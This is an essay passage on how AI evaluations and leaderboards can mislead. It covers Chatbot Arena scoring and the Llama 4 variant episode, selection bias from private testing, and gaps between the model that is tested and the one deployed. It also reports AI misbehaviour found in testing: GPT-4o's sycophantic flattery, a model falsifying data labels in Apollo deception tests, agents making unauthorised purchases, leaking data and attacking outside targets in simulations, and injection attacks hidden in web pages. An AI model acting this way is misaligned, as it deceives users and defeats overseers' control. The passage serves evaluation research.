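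P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 20 points gives a 53 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 100 points gives 64 percent. Arena's software computes the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. It can compare two models that have never been matched directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

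The leaderboard's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every model would not change them. A score of 1,300 therefore does not show how often a model's answers are wrong. At most, the leaderboard can predict how deployed models rank and how often users would prefer one to another.

Each score also has a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes between evenly matched models, which is 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6 after 3,000.

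### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. Meta's announcement included a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the score belonged to a different model, "an experimental chat version". This was easy to miss. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the programmer Simon Willison first reported that the released model was in second place, then corrected himself.

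LMArena then tested the model that people could download. On April 12 it ranked 32nd, according to *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025).

Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said the company tries out "all types of custom variants" and had optimised this one for chat, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. According to the same report, LMArena's rules didn't explicitly forbid what Meta had done. LMArena responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters, and promised to update its policies (Willison, 2025). It also released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, in which the model tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with a lot of emoticons.

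Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was critical of the company, but his account fits what Meta had already admitted about Chatbot Arena.

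The drop from second to 32nd probably exaggerates the difference between the two models, since many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score. The released Maverick was also decent for its time, ranking 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. But people who downloaded Maverick because it was second on the leaderboard got a different model from the one ranked there.

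LMArena also publishes a ranking with "style control", which adjusts for features such as the length and formatting of answers. The experimental model fell only to fifth place in that ranking. Either the adjustment missed much of what Meta had done to please voters, or the experimental model also gave better answers.

### What the audit found

Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that developers were routinely choosing which scores to publish. Cohere, which led the study, has its own models on the leaderboard, so it had a motive to find fault but also access to data that outsiders lack.

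The study covers about two million battles between 243 models from 42 developers. Because LMArena removes private tests from the data it releases, the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the Llama 4 release, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. They found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. They found none from academic laboratories.

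A model's answers about who trained it are not fully reliable. For example, another company's model built on Llama might also name Meta. But LMArena did not dispute the count of 27 in its reply. Meta seems to have been exceptional, because LMArena reported just over 300 pre-release tests and 400 public models in the site's first two years.

Developers also receive data from the site, since visitors' questions are sent to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of this data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. A developer gets more questions if it tests more variants or the site picks its models more often.

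The study's most striking figures on how often the site picked each model are less reliable. One model from OpenAI or Google appeared in 34 percent of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3 percent for a model from the startup Reka. Each daily figure comes from only 100 to 200 battles, and the researchers reported the highest for each developer. This selection favours developers with many models, so the true difference is probably smaller, though still large.

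Of the 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, although LMArena listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 24 percent in April 2023 to 44 percent in January 2025. A model that stopped competing in 2023 therefore has a score based mostly on English questions, even if people all over the world still use it.

### LMArena's defence

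In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena says that every developer may submit as many variants as it likes, within the site's capacity, and that large companies test more because they build more. As evidence, it says it tested nine pre-release models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere entered at least four of these as part of Singh and colleagues' study, and the researchers say the company had never tested private variants there before. They learned only in late 2024, after asking about something else, that other developers were doing so, and an open policy is of little use to developers who don't know about it.

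LMArena also says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. In the same reply, it promises that a future version of the policy will "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants, so the existing policy apparently didn't spell out the practice that the study criticised.

LMArena's other defence is that it publishes scores only for models that the public can use. Llama 4 was a recent exception. Even when developers follow the rule, it doesn't prevent selection, because a developer can test 27 variants and release the one that scores highest. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) complained that LMArena skipped over this point in its first replies. He wanted each top score to have a footnote giving the number of variants the developer tested and the scores of those it didn't release.

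### How much does picking the best one add?

Suppose a developer submits N equally good variants, each with a true score of μ, and the site measures each with standard error s. The measured scores are μ + sZ, where each Z is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. The chance that all N draws fall below z is Φ(z)^N, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function and φ below is the density. The highest measured score is therefore, on average,

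μ + s·c_N, where c_N = ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N−1) dz.

The integral has no exact solution for general N, as the essayist Gwern explains, but a computer can evaluate it.

| Variants tested | c_N | Expected excess if s is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

A score that is 20 points too high would hardly matter to users, who would prefer the model's answers to those of an equally good model 50 percent of the time instead of the predicted 53. But the extra points can move a model several places up a crowded leaderboard, and developers advertise their models' rankings.

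One of the study's recommendations is to cap the number of private variants. The table also weakens the case for this, because a cap of ten would still leave three-quarters of the bias that 27 variants produce.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, to LMArena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models scored between them. LMArena objected that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, which is correct. If the reported margins of about 21 points are 95 percent intervals, the standard error of each score is about 11 points, and two identical copies would differ by 12 points on average. But a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise, so the objection doesn't answer the criticism that choosing among versions inflates scores.

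The researchers also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models scored between them. Noise alone would seldom produce a difference that large, so the voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

The two sides also argued about how large the benefit can be. The study originally put it at around 100 points for ten variants, as The Decoder reported. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena pointed out that this number came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. LMArena's own simulation, which started from real votes, gave 11 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. The researchers later revised their figure to about 50 points for 20 variants that differ in quality.

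The two sides nearly agree about identical variants. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points, so the formula above gives 14 points for 50 variants, close to LMArena's 11. They disagree mainly about whether it counts as bias when a developer finds a better variant.

Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each measured score has a standard error of 10. The highest measured score will be about 45 points above the average variant's true score. Of this lead, 20²/(20² + 10²), or 80 percent, is real, so the winner is about 36 points better than the average variant and its score is about 9 points too high. The published score therefore describes the winner more accurately when the variants really differ than when they are all the same.

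LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. In this example, the released model's score is inflated by only 9 points. But a rival that could test only one variant gets neither those 9 points nor the other 36, so the leaderboard is a worse guide to which developer builds better models on average. The 36 points are also real only in the sense that Arena's voters would prefer the winner again.

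### What fresh votes can remove

Votes that arrive after the release have no selection bias, because the developer had not seen them when it chose the model. If Arena counted only these votes, the bias would disappear at once. If it adds m fresh votes to n old ones and weights them equally, a bias of b shrinks to

b × n / (n + m).

For example, if a model gained 20 undeserved points in a private test with 1,200 votes, it would still have 7.5 of them after 2,000 fresh votes and about 2 after 12,000. LMArena is therefore right that the bias fades as people keep voting. But the developer's announcement and the news coverage come on launch day, when the bias is largest.

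Stopping a private test early makes the problem worse. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that, among equally good models, half of the total bias comes from the first quarter of the observations, so the leader's score per vote is twice as inflated at that point as at the end. A developer that picks its winner after a few hundred votes is mostly choosing the luckiest model, although the same luck makes the launch score look better.

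Readers could correct for selection if they had the data Willison asked for. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends a Bayesian method that moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and moves noisier estimates further. In the example with 27 variants, a reader who knew all the scores would take 20 percent off the winner's lead over the average, but a reader who sees only the winner's score doesn't know how much to subtract.

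### Tuning and leaked answers

Meta had tuned the experimental Maverick to please the kind of people who vote on Chatbot Arena, so new votes from the same people would presumably have favoured it again rather than dropping it to the released version's 32nd place. Choosing the highest-scoring version, tuning to a test and training on leaked answers can all raise a score, but they differ in what happens to the gain when the model is tested again.

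| Source of the gain | New data from the same kind of test | Other users and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the luckiest of several scores | Disappears | Disappears |
| Tuning to the test | Mostly remains | May shrink or disappear |
| Training on leaked answers | Disappears if the questions are new | Mostly disappears |

Chatbot Arena has no answer key to leak, which is one of its advantages over fixed exams. The closest thing to a leak is training on questions that will come up again. Of the questions Cohere's models received from the site in December 2024, 7.3 percent came up again word for word in January, or 9 percent including close paraphrases.

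Singh and colleagues measured what a developer can gain from such data. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model identically, except that battles from the site made up 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training examples. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from visitors to the site. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5 percent of the comparisons, the one with 30 percent won 42.7 percent, and the one with 70 percent won 49.9 percent. The Arena data did not improve results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the three copies scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent.

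The study describes the improvement from 23.5 to 49.9 percent as a relative gain of 112 percent. LMArena objected that this doesn't show a 112 percent gain on the leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model. The objection is fair. ArenaHard's rankings agree closely with the leaderboard's, but that agreement may not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of question.

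Still, by the Bradley-Terry formula, raising the win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent against the same opponent adds about 205 points, ten times what a developer gains by picking the luckiest of 27 equal variants. If even a quarter of that gain carried over to human voters, tuning would add more points than selection. A large developer that already trains on plenty of chat data would probably gain less than this small model did.

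Researchers worried about reused tests long before chatbots. In computer vision, thousands of researchers spent years improving their models on the same public test photographs, known as ImageNet. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by the same method in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. They concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that years of reuse had done little to distort the scores.

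That result is reassuring about rankings, but it doesn't carry over easily to Chatbot Arena. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog however many times researchers use it, so a model that gets better at the ImageNet test has usually got better at recognising objects. Voters' preferences are less closely tied to quality, because a model can win votes with longer answers and a friendlier tone without being more useful at work.

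Some evidence suggests that the leaderboard and everyday use had diverged by spring 2025. Willison noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he used most, was in 20th place on Chatbot Arena. It ranked first in monthly usage on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch easily between different companies' models. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, suggested OpenRouter's usage figures as an alternative ranking, because its customers choose models for real tasks and pay for them. These figures also reflect price and habit, and a single large customer can change them. OpenRouter's customers may also want different things than Arena's voters do. The usage figures would have been more useful to a company choosing a model for programming, though the votes might have been more useful to one building a companion for casual chat.

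### What has changed since 2025

In May 2025, a month after the dispute, LMArena (2025) published a new policy that explicitly allows all developers to test several variants before release. If a developer tested more than ten at once, the site would mark the score as "provisional" until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. This threshold was odd because ten variants already produce most of the bias.

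In September 2025 the site replaced the label with "preliminary" and applied it to every model that a developer had tested anonymously before release, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). This closes the loophole for developers with ten variants or fewer. But the policy now requires only "enough" fresh votes instead of a specific number, and it doesn't specify whether Arena then drops the old votes. Arena can drop them at its discretion, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards from votes cast since July 1, without giving a reason.

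Other changes deal with complaints about unequal treatment. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. Since July 2025 it has also given less weight to battles between models that meet often, so that models shown more often don't have more influence on the scores. The new weighting doesn't change how much data each developer receives.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy of April 2026, also addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score for a model available only on Arena must release the model elsewhere within two weeks and confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one tested. Arena removes the score if they differ. The policy still lets developers choose the system prompt for the test, which may differ from the one in their own apps. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version that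 appears to be more recent, omits this permission.

Arena has not adopted the study's main proposals, which were to stop developers from withdrawing variants and to publish every score. A developer may still test several variants and withdraw any of them, and Arena sends the results only to that developer. If a model is already public, the developer can't stop a test once Arena has started it, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

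NIST applies that stricter rule to everything it receives. It also accepts only one face recognition algorithm per developer every four months, so entering 27 would take almost nine years. Developers gain less from repeated attempts at NIST because it runs every algorithm on the same photographs. An identical copy would get an identical score, whereas on Chatbot Arena it would get a new set of votes and could score higher by chance.

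Arena's rules are stricter than NIST's in one respect, because NIST doesn't require developers to sell what they submit. A buyer who looks up a model on Arena at least knows that the developer has released something under that name. But the buyer has to rely largely on the developer's written assurance that the released model is the one Arena tested, since the policy doesn't explain how Arena would detect a difference. The developer also only has to keep the model available for 30 days.

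## Is the evaluated language model the one that users get?

A developer's written assurance to Arena that it has released the tested model may be out of date within weeks. The developer or hosting company that runs a chatbot can change the model without changing its name. The chatbot's answers also depend on other things besides the model.

### What a served model consists of

When people say that two companies offer the same model, they usually mean that both use the same *weights*, the billions of numbers that the model learned in training. But the same weights can produce different answers depending on how each company runs them.

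A company may round a model's weights to save memory, which can change some answers. A model with 120 billion weights takes up 240 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 60 at 4 bits. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined seven companies that host other developers' models, and only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision of each model. Together AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq served the same weights without disclosing the precision.

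The company also decides how long the model may work on a problem before answering, a setting called *reasoning effort*. It chooses which tools the model can use, such as web search. Without them, the model has to answer from memory. The company may also add filters that block some questions or answers. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies default filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own developer interface does not.

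Some services also *route* requests, meaning that they pass some to a different model. When a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 triggers its safeguards, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, so it hardly affects an average score. But an evaluator who wanted to know how Fable 5 handles those requests would mostly be testing Opus 4.8.

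The system prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports testing four models on email, purchases and similar tasks in simulated workplaces. It ran the test with and without a "confirmation policy", which tells the model when to ask the user before acting. The table shows how often each model caused harm such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak.

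| Model | Without the policy | With the policy (users' default) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Sol causes harm more than five times as often as Astra without the policy, but less than three times as often with it. Luna and Sol also swap ranks, although the differences between them are small enough to be chance. An evaluator who left out the policy would have identified the safest model but greatly overstated how dangerous the other three are in normal use.

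One line of instructions can have an even larger effect. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The rate for a customer will depend on the instructions that customer writes.

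### One name, two models

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a model called o3 and invited ARC Prize, a nonprofit, to test it. ARC Prize's benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. People find most of the puzzles easy, but earlier language models had done badly on them.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 solved 75.7 percent of 100 unpublished puzzles with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5 percent with 1,024 samples. Computing cost about $27 per puzzle with six samples and $4,560 with 1,024, at prices that ARC Prize updated a year later. OpenAI's previous general-purpose model, GPT-4o, had scored 5 percent.

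ARC Prize tested o3 again after OpenAI released it in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41 percent at low reasoning effort and 53 percent at medium. At medium effort, the model returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score to 60 percent, still well below the December result.

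OpenAI confirmed that the April model was different from the December version. OpenAI had trained the April model to work with images and tuned it for chat and other products. Customers also could not get the computing power used for the December scores. OpenAI had trained the December version on 75 percent of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but had not directly trained the released one on them. The two therefore differed in version, configuration and preparation for the test. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each difference affected the scores, because ARC Prize never had a December version without the puzzle training.

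The highest effort setting might have come closer to the December scores. At that setting, the model returned only 37 of 100 answers, and about 30 of them (82 percent) were correct. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because there were too few answers. The model also tended to finish the easier puzzles first, so 82 percent probably overstates its accuracy. Depending on the 63 missing answers, the true score could have been anywhere from 30 to 93 percent.

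The December test poorly predicted how many puzzles the released o3 would solve. It better predicted o3's rank, since the April version at medium effort was still the strongest publicly available model that ARC Prize had tested. The December score of 87.5 percent was also a correct upper bound for the two settings that ARC Prize could score, as neither came near it. But a company planning a product around o3 needed to know the released model's score, and the December test would have badly misled it.

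OpenAI was more open about the difference between the tested and released models than Meta was about Llama 4 in the same month. ARC Prize added a notice to its December article on the day of the release and published the new scores six days later. It could do this only because it had its own puzzles and kept testing. An evaluator with access only before the release could not have corrected the first score.

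### What outside testers receive

Outside testers often check models for dangerous behaviour in the last days or weeks before release, while the developer is still working on them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" of GPT-6 Astra. It had three days, and for two of them it had fast access to a *checkpoint* (a saved state of the model) whose written reasoning it could read. Other outside testers have had anywhere from no time before a release to more than 20 working days.

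In one of Apollo's tests, a near-final version of Astra had to label data for simulated research into the welfare of AI models. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Allowing only for chance, the near-final version's true rate is between about 0.10 and 0.27 percent, which is precise enough for most purposes. But "near-final" implies that OpenAI changed something afterwards. More runs on that version couldn't show what changed, and readers have to take OpenAI's word that it didn't matter. Apollo considered the low rates weak evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because it had little time.

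The configuration varies between tests even within one system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety testing. OpenAI itself tested jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, without the safeguards it uses in production. The security firm Gray Swan tested how well a checkpoint with safeguards enabled resisted instructions hidden in web pages and files. With 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5 percent of scenarios, compared with 27 percent for Sol. Gray Swan's result is more direct evidence of how the public version behaves than OpenAI's jailbreak results are.

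The older models in such a comparison may have changed too. OpenAI notes that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. The "GPT-5.6 Sol" in the September 2026 card may therefore differ from the "GPT-5.6 Sol" in its own launch documents. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had used the wrong configuration to run the test. An outside tester with three days to evaluate a model could make the same mistake.

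Outside evaluators sometimes get to test a model but not its successor. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 but did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 percent. Anthropic cautions that this test does not predict real-world behaviour, but the difference suggests that AISI's findings on how readily Mythos 5 causes harm would be out of date for Mythos 5.1, and probably too pessimistic.

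### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model can also get worse after its release. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had made several changes, including adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

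Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it despite the testers' doubts.

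The A/B test's failure is surprising because it tested the right model, with the right settings, on the people who would be using it. It therefore had no version or configuration gap and almost no setting gap. It missed the problem because it measured whether users approved of the answers, and people often approve of flattery. An outside evaluator with perfect access would have made the same mistake using the same measure.

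Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Someone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT throughout that week would have gotten the old version, the new one, the new one with a changed prompt, and then the old one again.

OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. An evaluation from the launch might still have been a reasonable guide to the model's mathematical ability a year later, but a poor guide to how the model would treat a user in distress.

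### No chain of custody

When a developer announces an update, outsiders at least know to be careful with old results. Abraham and Bucknall studied whether outsiders can notice unannounced updates. They tested whether public information provides a *chain of custody*, a checkable link from a published evaluation to the model now in use.

They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They scored each on up to 29 questions about version names, change notices, safety reports and similar matters. OpenAI scored highest with 23 of 37 points and Meta lowest with 8, and the average was 16.4. The individual answers are more informative than the totals:

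| What the company provides | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered versions | 9 |
| Public release notes | 8 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can keep using | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias stands for | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names a fixed snapshot | 1 |
| A way to match a response to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 |

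A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model, while an *alias* is a name that the company can point at successive versions. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months, or about one every two months. A customer who chose it for its benchmark score would have been using a different model by the next quarter without changing any code. DeepSeek published these changes in its release notes, but a score reported only for "deepseek-chat" is of little use without a date.

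Anthropic is the only company that names a fixed snapshot in its safety evaluation. It states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations used the final released version. But some of the results on dangerous capabilities in the card are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 show why customers usually can't confirm that they are getting the model that was evaluated. The system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers request snapshots with names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results. Even if it did, customers would have to trust OpenAI that its servers were running that snapshot with the tested prompt and filters.

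Release notes help only a little, because companies announce new models and prices far more reliably than changes in behaviour. Only three or four of the nine companies describe behaviour changes for individual versions (the paper gives both numbers), and two flag changes that affect safety. None of the seven companies with a consumer chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

Customers who use a model through a hosting company have to keep track of the host as well as the developer. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock planned to offer it for another 143 days. The host Replicate has the best identifier in the study. It labels each deployment with a *hash*, a short code calculated from the files, which changes if anyone alters them. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that fixed identification is feasible, which seems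 right. They go a little too far in also writing that an evaluator can use the hash to confirm that the deployed model is identical to the tested one, because the customer sees only a label and has to trust Replicate to run the matching files.

One person assigned the study's scores, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the companies independently. The evidence was all public, so a zero means that outsiders can't verify something, though the company may still do it internally. Parts of Meta's service were behind a waiting list at the time, which may have lowered its score.

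More importantly, the study measured disclosure, not behaviour, so it shows that silent changes would be hard to notice but doesn't estimate how many there were or how much they mattered. If most of them were bug fixes, the missing link would matter little. The GPT-4o update is one reason to think some changes are more serious.

Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking, while the other five have broader clauses about competing products that might cover it. This count probably overstates the obstacle for independent evaluators, who regularly publish scores for these companies' models. Competitors do risk losing access, as OpenAI did when Anthropic cut it off from Claude in July 2025. News reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

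### Detecting a change from outside

An evaluator can check for changes without the company's help by asking the model the same questions again, much as a police force could rerun a fixed set of photographs through its face recognition software. This is harder with language models because they usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently. A single changed answer therefore doesn't show that the model has changed, and the evaluator has to compare how often each answer occurs.

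Suppose an evaluator asks a model to name a colour, and it answers "blue" 60 percent of the time. Later the rate seems to have fallen. If p₁ and p₂ are the true rates before and after, the number of answers needed each time is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

for a test that detects a real change 80 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time. A fall from 60 to 30 percent takes about 40 answers before and 40 after. A fall from 60 to 50 percent takes nearly 400. Short answers are cheap, so even 400 is affordable, and an evaluator can combine many prompts to pick up smaller changes.

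A more sensitive method uses probabilities. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, or piece of a word, and some developer interfaces return these numbers. If the model gave "blue" a probability of 0.612 in March and gives it 0.548 for the same prompt in April, something has probably changed. An evaluator needs only a few requests to detect this. The probabilities also vary slightly between runs of the same model, because of how the computers group and round their calculations, so the evaluator has to measure that variation first. Companies can also stop returning the probabilities.

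Repeated checks need a lower false alarm rate. At a rate of 5 percent, an evaluator who checks every week would report two or three changes a year to a model that never changed. At 0.1 percent, the evaluator would report a false change about once in 20 years, but each check would need more requests.

An evaluator can check a host's copy of an open-weight model by running the published weights on its own computers and comparing the answers. The only baseline for a closed model is its own past behaviour, which testers with pre-release access are well placed to record. Apollo, for example, could have used an hour of its three days to collect answers to a few hundred secret prompts, then sent the same prompts with the same settings on launch day. Matching answers would be good evidence that the public got the version Apollo had tested. If the answers differed, Apollo could ask OpenAI why, though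 the cause might only be a change to the system prompt or a filter.

None of these methods shows whether a change matters. Rounding the weights slightly differently could shift many probabilities without affecting anyone. A small amount of training could make a model sycophantic while barely changing how it names colours. Evaluators still have to repeat the tests that people care about, and detecting changes mainly helps them decide when to do so.

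### The developer interface and the chat window

Evaluators usually reach a model through its *API*, the interface for programmers, because it lets them send thousands of questions automatically. Most of the public uses a website or an app, where the company may add its own instructions, tools and safeguards. Results from the API may therefore not hold for the website or app.

Suppose an evaluator uses the API to send a chatbot 200 questions about how to vote, and 30 percent of the answers are wrong. The company could object that some of its safeguards run only in the app. As an outsider, the evaluator can't see which safeguards run where, and so can't dismiss the objection without further testing.

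The evaluator could find out by asking the same 200 questions in the app. If 28 percent of the app's answers are also wrong, missing safeguards can't explain most of the errors. If only 5 percent are wrong, the API result greatly overstated the error rate that the public sees.

However, the app isn't always the right thing to test, because many people use a model through another company's product, which connects to it through the API. OpenAI tested Astra for deception without the standard instructions it uses in its own products to discourage deception. The results are probably too pessimistic for ChatGPT users, but they may be more accurate for customers of a small company that built a product on the API and wrote its own instructions.

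Consumer products also change during studies. States United's *AI and Elections*, a test of answers to voters' questions, found that Google's AI began returning lists of links instead of written summaries around February 2, 2026. The change affected election questions more than others. An error rate measured for the written answers in January would have applied to very little of what voters saw in February.

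### When a version gap is tolerable

Some evaluation results remain valid after a model changes, so not every change requires a new evaluation. Whether a result remains valid depends mainly on whether the test measured what the model *can* do or what it *tends* to do.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model can help somebody build a weapon. The evaluator tests a version without safeguards, gives it plenty of computing power and good tools, and sees it fail all 300 independent attempts. By the 3/n rule given earlier, its success rate on such tasks is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the released version has the same weights with more refusals and less computing power, its success rate should be no higher, so the bound also applies to the released version even though the evaluator never tested it.

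Anthropic's practice of reporting the highest score from several internal versions of a model is sensible for dangerous capabilities. It errs on the side of caution, because the released version is unlikely to be more dangerous than the most dangerous version tested. On a leaderboard, where a high score is desirable, the same practice would make the developer look better than it should.

The bound is reliable only if the tested version performed as well as it could and nobody later adds anything important, such as better tools, more reasoning time or further training. The first condition is doubtful if the evaluator had three days to learn how to get good work out of the model. For open-weight models, further training is the hardest addition to rule out, since anyone who downloads one can train it. The bound can also be far too high to be useful for other purposes, as o3's December score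 was for people choosing a model to work with.

Tendencies don't consistently rise or fall with capability. A weaker version of a model may be more or less honest than a stronger one, and a little extra training can shift its honesty in either direction. The April update to GPT-4o greatly changed its manner but left its abilities roughly the same. Removing safeguards to measure capability makes the tested model an even worse guide to the deployed model's tendencies, because it changes whether the model refuses, which is one of the tendencies people want to know about.

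Developers sometimes apply findings about one version's tendencies to another. Anthropic assessed the alignment of Mythos 5 and concluded that Fable 5's would be similar, because the two are the same underlying model. This inference is plausible for ordinary requests, which the same weights answer in both versions. It is weaker for restricted requests to Fable 5, because Opus 4.8 answers those. Anthropic released the successors to both versions in the same way, with Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, for vetted customers.

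If a safeguard only blocks harmful text, testing the model without it gives nearly an upper bound on the deployed system's bad behaviour. If the safeguard is an instruction, it is only a reasonable guess that the test gives an upper bound, because a model told to be careful about purchases could become less careful about other things. The confirmation policy lowered the overall rate of harm for all four of OpenAI's models, but Astra's rate of data leaks was 4.3 percent without it and 4.5 percent with it, a difference that is probably noise.

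To assess honesty, flattery or recklessness, an evaluator therefore has to test the released version with the instructions and tools that people will use, and test it again when it changes. Abraham and Bucknall propose criteria for which changes should trigger a new test. Repeating a test usually takes much less work than designing it, as long as the evaluator has kept the questions secret and still has access to the model.

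## Does a language model behave under test as it does in use?

An evaluator who tests the exact version that people use may still misjudge it, because users' requests differ from test questions and the model may recognise a test. How much this matters depends on whether the test measures what the model can do (its *capability*) or what it tends to do (its *propensity*).

A single success in any setting proves that a model has a capability. A model's propensity is how often it behaves in a certain way, which can change with the wording of a request, the tools available or the length of the conversation. A propensity test therefore has to resemble use much more closely than a capability test does.

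### Predicting one benchmark from another

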